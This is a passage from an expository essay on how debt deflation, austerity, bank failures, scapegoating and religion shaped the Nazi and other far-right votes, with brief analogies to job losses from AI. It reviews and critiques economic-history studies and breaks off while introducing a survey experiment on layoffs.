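The way Germans remembered 1923 also changed. In the early years of West Germany's parliament, speakers who mentioned the hyperinflation used it more often to argue for public spending, including help for people still suffering from its effects, than for fiscal discipline. Barkhausen found that fiscal discipline became the main lesson only from the late 1980s, when few speakers were old enough to have lived through the hyperinflation as adults. People who confuse the hyperinflation with the Great Depression will naturally connect inflation with Hitler.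 Galofré-Vilà cites a survey by Haffert and colleagues in which about half of Germans thought the Depression had been a time of high inflation, and fewer than 5 percent knew that prices had fallen.

### Farm debts and falling prices

The falling prices of the Depression were especially hard on farmers, who had borrowed heavily before 1929. *Debt Deflation and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Albers, Kersting and Reiske, 2026) studies how this affected their votes. In an invented example, a farm earns 4,000 marks a year and owes 10,000 marks at 8 percent interest. In the slump its revenue falls by 30 percent and its costs by 20 percent, but its interest stays at 800 marks a year.

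| Marks per year | Before the slump | During the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Costs | 2,800 | 2,240 |
| Left before interest | 1,200 | 560 |
| Interest | 800 | 800 |
| Left for the family | 400 | −240 |

A debt-free neighbor with the same revenue and costs also has 640 marks less than before, but he still has 560 marks to live on. The indebted farmer is 240 marks short before feeding his family. He can borrow more, which raises next year's interest, or sell some cows, which reduces next year's revenue. If neither is enough, his creditors can force him to sell the farm.

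The inflation had wiped out most of the value of older mortgages, so much of this debt was recent. In an earlier version of their work, Albers, Kersting and Reiske (2024), in *Losing the Country*, found that its growth had different causes before and after 1929. From 1924 to 1928 farms ran primary deficits, which means that they spent more than they took in even before paying interest. From 1929 to 1932, deflation pushed their debts to unsustainable levels. A simple equation shows how both causes work:

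$$b_t = \frac{1+i}{1+\pi_t}\, b_{t-1} + d_t$$

Here $b_t$ is a farm's debt divided by the value of what it produces in year $t$, $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi_t$ is the change in farm prices and $d_t$ is the primary deficit as a share of the value of output. The equation assumes the farm produces the same amount every year. Suppose interest is 8 percent and the farm just covers its costs before interest, so $d_t$ is zero and it borrows to pay the interest. With stable prices, its debt grows by 8 percent a year relative to the value of its output. If prices fall by 10 percent, the fraction is 1.08 divided by 0.90, and the debt grows by 20 percent relative to the value of output.

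AI could put borrowers in a similar position without a general fall in prices. A translation agency that borrowed to expand would still owe the same payments if AI halved the price of a translated page. An employee with a mortgage faces a milder version of the problem when her pay falls. The German crisis was broader because it affected most farmers in a district at once and nearly all prices were falling, which central banks now try to prevent.

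### How much the farm debts mattered

Albers and colleagues calculated each county's exposure to debt deflation from its farm debt and its mix of products before the crisis. The product mix matters because some farm prices fell further than others, so if two counties had equal debts, the one whose products lost more of their value would find the debts harder to repay. A count of bankrupt farms would not have been a good measure, since farms also fail because of bad harvests or bad management.

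In counties where exposure to farm debt was one standard deviation higher, the rise in the Nazi vote between 1928 and 1932 was 0.2 standard deviations larger. If exposure was unrelated to other causes, it would account for only about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in that rise between counties. Most of the votes came from agrarian and conservative parties, which fits King and colleagues' estimate that helpers on family farms and domestic employees left the nationalist DNVP in large numbers.

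The effect remained when Albers and colleagues controlled for income losses, unemployment and austerity, which suggests that debt influenced voters in some way other than by making them poorer. In the example of the two neighbors, the indebted farmer would have been more likely to turn to the Nazis even though both had lost 640 marks.

However, the result depends on how well the controls measure income. Counties whose products fell furthest in price also lost more income, so the exposure measure partly reflects income loss. If the income figures are inaccurate, some of the effect of lower income will look like an effect of debt. The fall in food prices that Brey and Facchini traced to the cities' lost exports could also have changed farmers' votes even if they had no debt. Both explanations may well be right, since lower prices hurt every farmer and were more dangerous for those in debt.

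In the 2024 version, Albers and colleagues estimate that debt deflation added more than 8 percentage points to the Nazis' rural vote. In both versions, they argue that it was decisive for Hitler's rise. They estimate in the 2026 version that without debt deflation, the Nazis' national vote would have been too small to stop less extreme parties from forming a majority coalition against them. They call debt deflation a "plausibly necessary condition" for Hitler's rise.

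The arithmetic is believable. In July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won just under 52 percent of the vote, so they would have lost their joint majority if about 2 points had gone to other parties. If a third of all votes were rural, 8 points of the rural vote would be worth 2.7 points nationally. But when a majority is this narrow, anything that added 2 points to the Nazi vote can seem necessary to it. Stögbauer and Komlos made a similar claim about unemployment.

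Even a majority on paper might not have kept Hitler out, because the other parties would still have needed the anti-republican DNVP. Hindenburg could also appoint a chancellor without a parliamentary majority who governed by emergency decree, as Brüning had. The evidence that debt deflation won the Nazis many rural votes is considerably stronger than the evidence that Hitler could not have come to power without it.

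### Swiss franc loans in Hungary

Hungary offers a clearer test of whether debt itself changes votes. From 2000 the government subsidized mortgages in forints, the national currency. It reduced the subsidy in 2004, and people who borrowed after that mostly took loans in Swiss francs, which carried lower interest rates. By September 2008 two thirds of household debt was in foreign currency. The forint then lost about a quarter of its value against the franc before the election of April 2010. If the franc became 25 percent more expensive, a family that owed the equivalent of 4 million forints would owe 5 million.

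The far-right vote, nearly all of it for Jobbik, rose from 2.2 percent in 2006 to 16.7 percent in 2010. Jobbik was close to an extremist party in the sense used here. It competed in elections, but it had a paramilitary wing that was banned in 2009, and some observers called it fascist.

Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, compared 3,475 zip codes by the share of their housing loans that were in foreign currency. They controlled for debt relative to income, so the places they compared had similar total debts in different currencies. The far-right gain would have been 4.4 points larger in an area where every loan was in foreign currency than in one where every loan was in forints. The average share was 63 percent, which implies that foreign-currency debt added about 2.8 points, a fifth of the total rise. Gyöngyösi later put its contribution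 at about 25 percent of the rise in the International Economic Association's *Featured economist, June 2024*.

Gyöngyösi and Verner found a smaller effect when they used the actual increase in debt, with an increase worth 10 percent of local income adding 1.6 points to the far-right vote. The average increase was 8.7 percent of income, which would explain only about 1.4 points, or a tenth of the rise in the far-right vote. Even in the quarter of areas with the lowest share of foreign-currency loans, the far-right vote rose from 2.4 to 13.7 percent, so most of the increase must have come from other causes or from effects shared by the whole country.

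The evidence that the loans had some effect is strong. Areas with many and few foreign-currency loans had voted alike in the elections from 1998 to 2006, and areas with more of these loans had not favored the far right more in 1939. The difference that appeared in 2010 remained in 2018. The effect changed little when Gyöngyösi and Verner allowed for rising local unemployment. A survey from February 2010 found a similar pattern among individual voters. Thirty percent of far-right supporters had a foreign-currency loan, compared with 22 percent of center-right and 16 percent of center-left supporters. Only 191 respondents supported the far right, so these percentages are rough.

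The far right did not gain more where more people fell behind on forint loans, so financial trouble alone did not have the same effect. Gyöngyösi and Verner think this is because Jobbik promised relief to people with foreign-currency loans. They cite a study by Ahlquist and colleagues, which found that struggling foreign-currency borrowers in Poland were also more likely to support a right-wing populist party that offered them generous terms.

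Falling house prices can reduce net worth too. In the Nordic countries, Ansell, Hjorth and colleagues found in *Sheltering Populists?* (2022) that the radical right gained more support where house prices had done worse. In Hungary, the effect of the loans shrank only slightly when Gyöngyösi and Verner controlled for local house prices, so falling home values were not its main cause. A homeowner whose house has lost value can often stay in it and keep making the same payments, but a family with a franc loan had to pay more forints straight away. Verner said in MIT News' *How the debt crisis of 2008-09 fueled populist politics* that the debt crisis "touched people every single month in their pocketbook".

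## Spending cuts and tax rises

People who lose by a spending cut can find out which minister signed it, whereas no single person decided the fall in the forint that increased Hungarian families' debts. Germans called Brüning the "Hunger Chancellor". *Fatal Austerity* (Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a nursery rhyme that warns children he will come with his ninth emergency decree and make mincemeat of them.

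Governments often cut spending during a slump, when tax revenue falls, so researchers have to separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of the slump.

### What the decrees cut and taxed

Brüning's program consisted of five decrees, which Ettmeier and colleagues describe in detail.

| Decree | Cuts | Taxes and other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1930 | Stricter conditions for social benefits | Extra income tax for public employees; higher income tax for single people; new beer and citizen taxes; higher unemployment insurance contributions |
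| 1 December 1930 | Civil servants' salaries | Higher income, citizen, beer and tobacco taxes |
| 5 June 1931 | Public salaries, unemployment benefit and child supplements; a longer wait for benefit | New "crisis tax" |
| 6 October 1931 | Public salaries; public employees' pensions, by 5 to 75 percent; no new public buildings for two and a half years | Bakers must use more German potato flour |
| 8 December 1931 | Civil servants' salaries, by 9 percent | Sales tax up from 0.85 to 2 percent; wages under existing agreements down 10 to 15 percent; rents down 10 percent |

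From the summer of 1930, an unmarried ministry clerk would have paid more income tax on two grounds, and by the end of 1931 would have taken four pay cuts. Unemployed people lost benefits, and for a time in 1931 the rules excluded nearly everyone under 21 from welfare. The sales tax affected all consumers. Income tax rates rose by a larger percentage in lower brackets than in higher ones.

Prices were falling too, so the cuts were smaller in real terms than they looked. Ho, Lin and Yeh calculate in *The Borchardt Hypothesis* that public spending per person, at all levels of government, fell by 29 percent between 1930 and 1932, but by only 10 percent after adjusting for prices. If a clerk's pay and prices both fell by 20 percent, he could buy as much as before but would have more trouble paying a mortgage.

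The national government ordered the cuts, but local and state governments made most of them. Municipalities and administrative districts made about 40 percent and the states another 22 percent, according to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues. Local and state governments had little choice, because they could no longer borrow abroad and the national government controlled the main taxes.

### Comparing cities, districts and neighbors

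Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the budgets of 98 cities with more than 50,000 people to relate city spending to the Nazi vote in the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. They controlled for unemployment and for the number of new apartments, a rough guide to the local economy. Their instrument, each city's reliance on national transfers in 1929, had no clear relation to the city's religion, unemployment or building activity, which makes it more credible.

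For about a thousand districts, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues had tax records but no spending figures, so they measured austerity there as the rise in the average tax rate (tax paid divided by taxable income). This rate can change without a decree, because people who earn less move into lower tax brackets. The researchers therefore needed a second instrument, a shift-share measure with tax brackets in place of industries. They predicted the rise in a district's average tax rate from the share of its taxable income that was in each bracket beforehand and the national rise in that bracket's rate. For example, if the rate on low incomes rises by 20 percent and the rate on high incomes by 5 percent, a district with 80 percent of its taxable income in the low bracket can expect a rise of 17 percent, while a district with 20 percent can expect a rise of 8 percent. In practice, they used each district's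 average income tax rate in 1928, which was lower where more of the income was in the low brackets.

They also matched 459 districts along state borders with districts just across the border. These neighbors had similar jobs, religion and 1928 votes, but belonged to states with different budgets. Here they measured austerity by a state's "fiscal surplus", the logarithm of its income or wage tax revenue minus the logarithm of state and municipal spending.

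The table shows how many standard deviations higher the Nazi vote was for each additional standard deviation of austerity. The right-hand column gives results from other versions of the same comparisons, some of which are in the appendix to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues' working paper.

| Comparison | Stronger result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| City spending, all four elections | 0.55 using total spending | 0.10 using spending per inhabitant |
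| Income tax by district | 0.16 for 1930 and March 1933 | 0.08 for 1930 and both 1932 elections |
| Wage tax by district | 0.19 for 1930 and March 1933 | 0.01 for 1930 and both 1932 elections |
| Neighbors across state borders | 0.28 using wage taxes | 0.18 using income taxes and a constant for each district |

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues summarize the effect as between a quarter and half of a standard deviation. Their tables support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

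The gap between 0.55 and 0.10 probably comes from the unit of measurement. Total spending varies mostly because cities differ in size, so a change of one SD is likely to be much bigger than most cities went through in two years. One SD of spending per inhabitant is closer to the size of an actual cut. Judging by the averages and spreads for each election, the Nazi vote in these cities had an SD of about 11 percentage points across the four elections. An effect of 0.55 SD would then be about 6 points, and an effect of 0.10 SD only about 1 point, though the smaller effect is still clearly different from zero.

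Using the transfer instrument raises the estimate for total spending from 0.55 to 0.68 but makes it much less precise, with plausible values from almost zero to 1.3. This is some evidence that local hardship did not create the whole result, but it tells us little about the result's size.

The wage tax result depends on the unfree election of March 1933. It also relies on a questionable measure of austerity. The average wage tax rate fell by about a fifth between 1928 and 1932, presumably because wages fell, so a district with "more austerity" was often one where the rate had fallen less.

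The income tax result is more reliable. Where a district's average tax rate rose by 10 percent, the Nazi vote share rose by about half a percentage point more than elsewhere. The rate rose by 17 percent in the average district, which would imply a Nazi gain of a little under one point. Most of these votes came from small parties, which King and colleagues also found losing voters to the Nazis. In the cities, Brüning's Center party lost the most votes where spending fell most.

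The income tax effect is nearly three times as large with the tax instrument as without it, and Galofré-Vilà and colleagues see no obvious reason for the difference. One possibility is that the instrument also identifies poor farming districts. Farmers there faced low prices and heavy debts, which could have turned them toward the Nazis even if taxes had stayed the same.

A simple comparison of neighbors across a border may reflect long-standing differences between states, because the fiscal surpluses on the two sides differed on average by about as much in 1928 as in 1932. Adding a constant for each district removes those differences. The effect is then 0.25 SD with wage taxes and 0.18 SD with income taxes, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

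The tax effect was stronger in districts with few blue-collar workers and in those with many self-employed people. This fits the earlier evidence on income loss, since shopkeepers had to pay the higher taxes out of falling revenue.

### Health spending and deaths

Of the types of city spending, cuts to health and welfare were most strongly associated with the Nazi vote. This category includes poor relief as well as clinics, and cities with many long-term unemployed people had to spend more on relief. Because the unemployed leaned toward the Communists, higher welfare spending could go with fewer Nazi votes even if the spending itself did not affect how anyone voted. But when Galofré-Vilà and colleagues controlled for the number of people on welfare, their estimate for total spending hardly changed.

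They then tested whether the cuts had increased Nazi support by making people's lives visibly worse, using death rates as the measure. Weekly health bulletins gave them the number of deaths in 51 large cities. If cuts in health spending drove voters to the Nazis by causing suffering that death rates reflect, then controlling for death rates should shrink the apparent effect of the cuts. The effect fell from 0.24 to 0.16 SD, and to 0.10 SD when they left out deaths from cancer and unspecified causes.

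This evidence is suggestive at best. In this smaller set of cities, the effect of health spending was barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little effect to explain. The result was also weaker for infant deaths, where one might expect poor health care to show first. Death rates had been declining and rose rapidly only after 1932, when the Nazis were already the largest party. Cities where deaths rose relative to other cities did swing more to the Nazis, but lost wages or bad housing could have caused both.

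### Lost output and jobs

Austerity can also hurt people who pay no new tax and receive no benefits. When a city stops building schools, bricklayers lose their jobs and spend less in the shops. Ettmeier and colleagues estimated how much damage the decrees did to the German economy as a whole, using monthly data from April 1927 to February 1935. The equation is

$$y_t = B_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{6} B_j\, y_{t-j} + u_t$$

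where $y_t$ is a list of six figures for month $t$: government spending, tax revenue, output (or unemployment), wholesale prices, the central bank's interest rate, and a variable that equals one in the five months with a decree and zero otherwise. The $B$ terms describe how each figure usually follows from the previous six months, and $u_t$ is whatever that pattern fails to predict. The researchers measured how the economy departed from its usual course after a decree, then recalculated its path without the decrees.

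They estimate that the decrees reduced output over Brüning's term by a total equal to 4.7 percent of Germany's 1932 output and put another 1.94 million people out of work. Output had fallen by 26 percent since 1928, so the decrees made a severe slump worse but did not cause most of it. The unemployment estimate is surprisingly large by comparison, since Ho and colleagues put the whole rise in unemployment between 1930 and 1932 at 2.5 million. It is hard to see how the decrees could account for over three quarters of that rise but a much smaller part of the fall in output.

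Five decrees in a turbulent economy are limited evidence. The October 1931 decree came two weeks after Britain left the gold standard, and the June decree came just before the German banks failed. Ettmeier and colleagues point out that the government had planned the June decree in May, and their results were similar when they left it out. They could not determine how much money each decree was meant to save, so they treated all five as equally large. In the 2024 version of the paper, the estimated effects of the decrees on spending and tax revenue are too imprecise to rule out zero. In the revised version, *Fatal Austerity* (2025), Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues describe the fall in spending as significant.

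These results are in tension with earlier work by the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl, which Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite. Ritschl found small fiscal multipliers for Germany in these years. The fiscal multiplier is the change in output for each mark added to or cut from government spending, so if cutting spending by 100 million marks reduces output by 50 million, the multiplier is 0.5. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues conclude that austerity cannot have done much to deepen the slump, and must therefore have influenced voters mainly through who paid more tax and who lost services.

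Both findings could be right, because the decrees did more than change the budget. The December 1931 decree ordered cuts in private wages and prices, which could depress the economy without saving the government any money. An announcement could also frighten people into spending less before the cuts began. Ettmeier and colleagues measured the effect of the decrees as a whole, and could not calculate a multiplier because they did not know the decrees' size in marks.

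Ettmeier and colleagues did not study votes, so their results do not show how many people turned to the Nazis because austerity had reduced their incomes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues controlled for unemployment and local output, so their estimates largely exclude the effect of these lost incomes on the Nazi vote. Including it would not necessarily make the estimates larger, because many people who lost their jobs turned to the Communists instead.

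### Whether Brüning had a choice

After the Second World War, most economists blamed Brüning for making the slump worse. In 1979 the economic historian Knut Borchardt argued that Brüning had almost no alternative. He pointed out that until early 1931 most people expected the economy to recover by itself. By the time the bank crisis had shown that it would not, nobody would lend to Germany, and international agreements prevented the central bank from creating the money. President Hindenburg also strongly opposed borrowing from France.

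Ritschl strengthened this argument by focusing on foreign debt. *Reparation transfers, the Borchardt hypothesis, and the Great Depression in Germany, 1929-1932* (Ritschl, 1998) argued that the Young Plan, a reparations agreement of 1929, had limited Germany's access to foreign credit. *Reparations, Deficits, and Debt Default* (Ritschl, 2012) explains how this worked. Under the earlier Dawes Plan, private lenders had first claim on Germany's foreign currency. As a simplified example, if Germany had 100 million marks in foreign currency and owed 80 million to American investors and 60 million in reparations, the investors would receive their full 80 million and the remaining 20 million would go to reparations. The Young Plan largely reversed the order, so reparations would get 60 million and the investors only 40 million.

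Private lenders reacted as soon as news of the plan leaked in March 1929, and Germany's net long-term borrowing abroad fell by 75 percent that year. In mid-1929, before Brüning took office, the central bank began giving the government short-term credit but demanded severe budget cuts in return. By spring 1931, Germany's foreign debt, including reparations, was close to a year's output.

Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich, another economic historian, rejected Borchardt's view in 1982. By the summer of 1931, cabinet members and government advisers were openly discussing plans to revive the economy, including an expansion of credit, so Brüning had other options. He also had a reason to refuse them, because he hoped that Germany's misery would persuade the Allies to give up reparations. In his memoirs he wrote that "from the disease we could create our weapon", in Ettmeier and colleagues' translation. Not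 all historians accept that he made the slump worse on purpose. Some think he wanted to show creditors that Germany would pay.

Ho and colleagues used an economic model to test one alternative, letting the mark fall in value. Germany kept the mark fixed to gold even after Britain abandoned the gold standard in September 1931. In the model, a weaker mark would have made German exports cheaper and so halved the decline in output between 1930 and 1932. Unemployment would have risen by about 0.5 million instead of 2.5 million. Inflation, which Germans feared most, would have stayed below 5 percent a year.

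The benefit of a devaluation depends on Germany's foreign debts, because a cheaper mark makes dollar debts harder to repay. In the model, a falling mark stops helping once foreign debt reaches 13.2 times the net worth of German firms. Ho and colleagues put the actual ratio at 6, counting only commercial debt. Reparations were about as large as the commercial debt, so including them would bring the ratio to about 12, and share prices were falling fast, which reduced firms' net worth and pushed the ratio higher. A devaluation would therefore have been much riskier without an agreement with Germany's creditors, so Ho and colleagues regard the creditors' cooperation as essential.

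The claim that Brüning had no alternative is more convincing for 1930 than for late 1931. By October 1931 the Allies had suspended reparations for a year, Germany had introduced controls on foreign exchange, and Britain had devalued. Brüning still issued two more harsh decrees. Even if he had to make cuts, he could have spread the burden differently, for example by raising the lowest tax rates less.

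Governments could face a milder version of this problem if AI reduces employment. Revenue from income tax and social insurance contributions would fall while more people claimed benefits. Most rich countries borrow in a currency they control or share with others, and have much more room to borrow than Germany had in 1931. A government that still responded with immediate cuts would add a second loss, and voters would know the government was responsible for it.

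### Cuts and votes since 2010

Recent studies also find that spending cuts help radical parties. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Thiemo Fetzer (2019) studied the welfare cuts that the British government began in 2010. The estimated loss per working-age adult ranged from under £200 a year in the City of London to over £900 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town. Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a radical right party that campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in places that lost more. In places with an average loss, he found that the cuts raised UKIP's vote share by 3.5 to about 12 percentage points, depending on the election. He concluded that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts.

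Leave won with 51.9 percent, so a shift of two points would have been enough to change the result. But Fetzer had to infer the effect on the referendum partly from the effect on support for UKIP, and many people who voted Leave had never supported that party. The cuts were also largest where many people already depended on benefits, often because local industry had closed decades before. UKIP grew rapidly in the same years as the cuts, so it may have gained in these places because of their long decline rather than the cuts. Fetzer partly answers this objection with survey data that follow the same people over time. Those who lost housing benefit because they had a spare room became more likely to support UKIP.

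*The Political Costs of Austerity* (Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, 2023) compared regions in several European countries across more than 200 elections. It combined the dates of national austerity programs with how strongly each region's public spending usually responds to changes in national spending. A 1 percent cut in regional public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points and lowered turnout. Output, employment and wages also fell, which supports the idea that austerity affects voters partly through their incomes.

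An effect of 3 points for each 1 percent is very large. In Weimar Germany, where real public spending per person fell by 10 percent, it would imply a gain of 30 points, but the Nazis gained 19 points between September 1930 and July 1932. The estimate comes from much smaller cuts and shouldn't be expected to hold for large ones. Many of the parties that Gabriel and colleagues count as extreme are also closer to today's radical right than to the Nazis.

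## Who is blamed and which parties offer relief

Two towns can lose the same number of jobs and vote quite differently afterwards. One reason is attribution, meaning whom voters blame for the loss. Another is political supply, meaning which parties offer an answer to it. Suppose a paper mill closes. If the owner moved production abroad, the workers may blame the owner, foreigners or the trade minister. If a flood destroyed the mill, they may blame nobody and be grateful for government help. Workers who blame the trade minister can vote for a different policy only if a party offers one.

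Ciobanu and van Spanje (2025) argue in *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad* that a shock from outside the country may even raise support for the government. According to the review *Political responses to economic shocks*, people who lose a job or income tend to want more redistribution, which helps the left. They also tend to trust political institutions less, which may lead them to radical parties or keep them from voting. Researchers do not yet know which conditions produce which result.

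In Hungary, Jobbik gained support from the Swiss franc loans it promised to relieve but not from other debts, which showed that it matters whether a party offers relief. The effect of blame is harder to study because voters who blame different people have usually suffered different losses. The German bank crisis of 1931 is a rare exception, because two banks of almost equal size failed and Nazi propaganda concentrated on one of them.

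### The bank failures of 1931

Doerr and colleagues had no records of individual loans, so they linked 5,610 joint-stock companies to banks using the bank that paid each company's dividends. That bank is a reasonable guide to who lent to the company, because German companies usually kept the same main bank for years and borrowed from it. They counted a city as exposed to Danatbank if the bank had a branch there or if its clients held more than the average share of local company assets, which was 11 percent. By this definition, 46 percent of the 209 cities were exposed.

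Incomes in the average city fell by 14.4 percent between 1928 and 1934. In exposed cities they fell by 7.8 percentage points more than in comparable cities in the same province. No city income figures exist for the years in between, so this comparison can't show when the extra loss occurred. Unemployment figures suggest it followed the bank's failure. Unemployment rose no faster in exposed cities between 1929 and 1931, but it rose by 5.4 points more from 1931 to 1932.

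Company records are consistent with this. Among 386 companies that reported their wage bills, Danatbank's clients cut theirs by 21 to 27 percentage points more than other companies did. The gap was similar among companies in the same city and industry. However, only 27 of the 386 companies were Danatbank clients.

Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote share rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in comparable ones, and that gap was the same in the elections of November 1932 and March 1933. The July 1932 gap equals about 17 percent of the average gain. Doerr and colleagues give 15 percent in their introduction, which matches a simpler comparison showing a gap of 2.5 points.

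Lost income seems to explain little of this. In cities where income fell by 10 points more, the Nazi gain was only about 0.4 points larger. At that rate, an extra fall of 7.8 points would account for about 0.3 of the 2.9 points. Using more formal methods, Doerr and colleagues also found that allowing for income reduced the effect of Danatbank by no more than a tenth.

This probably understates the effect of financial losses. Income in 1934 is a poor measure of how much income people had lost by July 1932, and income figures leave out savings that customers could not withdraw from a closed bank. The other 2.6 points could therefore include financial losses and fear as well as blame.

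### Two failed banks and one scapegoat

Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was a prominent Jewish banker. The Nazis had long claimed, falsely, that Jewish financiers were ruining Germany. Joseph Goebbels, who ran the party's propaganda, told his staff to use the crisis as proof that the republic was rotten. Regional Nazi newspapers singled out Goldschmidt alone among the directors of large banks, calling him a reckless gambler and accusing him of profiting from the bankruptcy.

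Mainstream newspapers also concentrated on Goldschmidt. In the German-language papers that Doerr and colleagues searched, most of them Austrian, mentions of him rose about fiftyfold at the height of the crisis, while mentions of the leading managers of Dresdner Bank and Deutsche Bank barely changed.

Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis. It had assets of about 2.5 billion marks, compared with Danatbank's 2.6 billion, and it too had many Jews in senior positions. Incomes fell by about 7 points more in cities where it was present, almost the same extra loss as in Danatbank's cities, but the Nazis gained no more there than elsewhere.

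The table shows the extra Nazi electoral gain between 1930 and July 1932 associated with each bank when Doerr and colleagues included both banks in the same comparison. It also groups the cities by their history of antisemitism, measured by votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War or by pogroms (violent attacks on Jewish communities) since the Middle Ages.

| Cities | Number | Danatbank (points) | Dresdner Bank (points) |
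|---|---|---|---|
| All | 196 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| No votes for antisemitic parties | 152 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Some votes for antisemitic parties | 44 | 6.2 | −1.7 |
| No earlier pogrom | 147 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| An earlier pogrom | 49 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Danatbank's failure was associated with an extra Nazi gain of 5 to 6 points in cities with a history of antisemitism and just under 2 points elsewhere. By a rough calculation, the 44 cities that had voted for antisemitic parties account for almost half of the overall effect, though they make up less than a quarter of the cities. Dresdner Bank's failure had no clear effect in any group.

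The contrast suggests that losing income was not enough by itself to move many voters to the Nazis. The party gained votes where people could blame the loss on a culprit it had already named, and gained most where earlier generations had also blamed Jews.

The difference between the banks is unlikely to be due to chance. The Dresdner estimate for all cities has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which is small enough to rule out an effect of 2.9 points.

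A more serious problem is that there were only two banks, and they differed in more than their managers' fame. Danatbank collapsed first and started the run, so its failure may have frightened people for reasons unrelated to Goldschmidt. No statistical method can separate these explanations with two cases. The results by local history help, because a bank closure should have been just as frightening in a city without an earlier pogrom. But the two groups of cities with a history of antisemitism are small, and about half the cities in one are also in the other, so they are not two independent tests.

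Other differences between the cities are a smaller concern. Danatbank's cities were larger, but after adjusting for population, Doerr and colleagues found that their incomes, unemployment and religious makeup before the crisis were similar to those of other cities. The bank had expanded in the 1920s and might have taken on weak clients, but companies that were already clients in 1923 cut their wage bills at least as much as newer clients did.

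The number of Jews in a city, or in its financial businesses, made no difference to the effect of Danatbank's failure. This fits a campaign against a nationally known banker better than resentment of local ones. *How failing banks paved Hitler's path to power* (Doerr, Peydró and Voth, 2019) also reports that marriages between Jews and non-Jews fell more sharply after the crisis in cities whose companies depended heavily on the two failed banks. Scapegoating is therefore the most likely reason for the difference between Danatbank and Dresdner Bank, but its exact share of the 2.9 points is unknown.

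### Clubs and churches

People often learn from others they know whom to blame and which party to support. Many Germans belonged to choirs, chess clubs, animal breeders' societies and veterans' associations. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted such groups in 229 towns and cities. Among similar towns, people joined the Nazi party at least 15 percent faster where associations were one standard deviation denser. The Nazis later won more votes in towns with more party members.

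Even a choir could help the Nazi Party recruit, because its members met every week and one enthusiastic member could bring others to a party meeting. In their 2013 working paper, Satyanath and colleagues found that the party recruited faster where there were more associations, whatever their type. They found no such link in German states with more stable governments, so whether clubs helped the party depended on political conditions.

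This complicates the common belief that an active local social life protects democracy. If the main employer in a town with many clubs closes because of AI, the clubs may make it easier for residents to find help and for a radical party to find recruits.

Catholic bishops, by contrast, warned Catholics against the Nazis for most of this period. In *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?*, Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017) found that religion explained more of the geographic variation in the Nazi vote than all other available variables combined. Their estimates on a conference poster imply that the Nazi vote share was 19 to 28 percentage points lower in an entirely Catholic place than in a similar place with no Catholics.

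Catholic and Protestant areas also differed in their economies, so Spenkuch and Tillmann used the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 to separate the effect of religion from other influences. The treaty let most princes choose the religion of their territories, so two neighboring villages could differ in religion in 1932 because their princes had chosen differently centuries earlier. The method could still mislead if the princes' choices also affected the villages in other ways, for example through their schools. Spenkuch and Tillmann found that the effect of religion remained even when they allowed for sizeable influences of this kind.

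Catholics might have rejected the Nazis because of their own beliefs or because their Church told them to, and two results together are good evidence that Church leaders mattered. Spenkuch and Tillmann located "brown priests", Catholic clergy who ignored their bishops and openly sympathized with the party, and found that Catholics and Protestants voted much more alike where such a priest was active. Catholic resistance also weakened after the bishops dropped their opposition to Hitler. Brown priests may have settled where parishioners already agreed with them, but that would not explain the second result, because the bishops changed their position for the whole country at once.

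The Church also warned Catholics against the radical left, but with much less success. King and colleagues likewise estimated that unemployed Catholics turned mainly to the Communists. A respected institution could keep many people away from one extremist party but not from another that offered the jobless work and benefits.

### Whether culture does the work

This evidence could suggest that culture determined who became a Nazi voter and the economy only triggered an existing predisposition. Religion predicts the vote better than any economic variable, and Danatbank's failure had its largest effect in cities with a history of antisemitism. In *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, Becker and Voth (2023) report that the Nazis won more votes and members where Christianity had only shallow roots, a pattern they trace back to the Middle Ages.

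A simple equation helps to separate the possibilities:

$$\Delta V_c = \alpha + \beta D_c + \gamma A_c + \delta\, D_c A_c + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $\Delta V_c$ is the Nazi gain in city $c$, $D_c$ is 1 if the city was exposed to Danatbank and 0 otherwise, and $A_c$ is 1 if the city had a history of antisemitism and 0 otherwise. Only $\gamma$ would be nonzero if culture alone mattered, and only $\beta$ if the economic shock alone mattered. The table's figures for antisemitic voting imply that $\beta$ is about 1.9 points and $\delta$ about 4.3, so most of the effect of Danatbank exposure in cities with such a history came from the combination of the two.

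Doerr and colleagues found no clear sign that the Nazis gained more in historically antisemitic cities without Danatbank, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The value of $\beta$ is also barely distinguishable from zero. In their 2019 summary, Doerr, Peydró and Voth wrote that in cities without a history of antisemitism, the bank crisis raised the Nazi vote only by lowering incomes.

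The best objection to the cultural explanation is that it cannot by itself account for the Nazis' rise between 1928, when they were still a tiny party, and 1932. Medieval pogroms and the religion of a sixteenth-century prince did not change in those years. Culture helps to explain why the party did better in one town than in another, but its support grew greatly almost everywhere, which the slump helps to explain.

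The economy also matters in practice, even if it is only a trigger, because a government may be able to prevent a bank run or replace lost wages, while it can't change a town's religious history within a few years.

### Blaming foreigners for automation

Experiments can hold the loss constant and change only its cause, which is impossible with historical election results. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 Americans to imagine a local company laying off 1,000 employees. They randomly gave each person one of three reasons for the layoffs: the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt.

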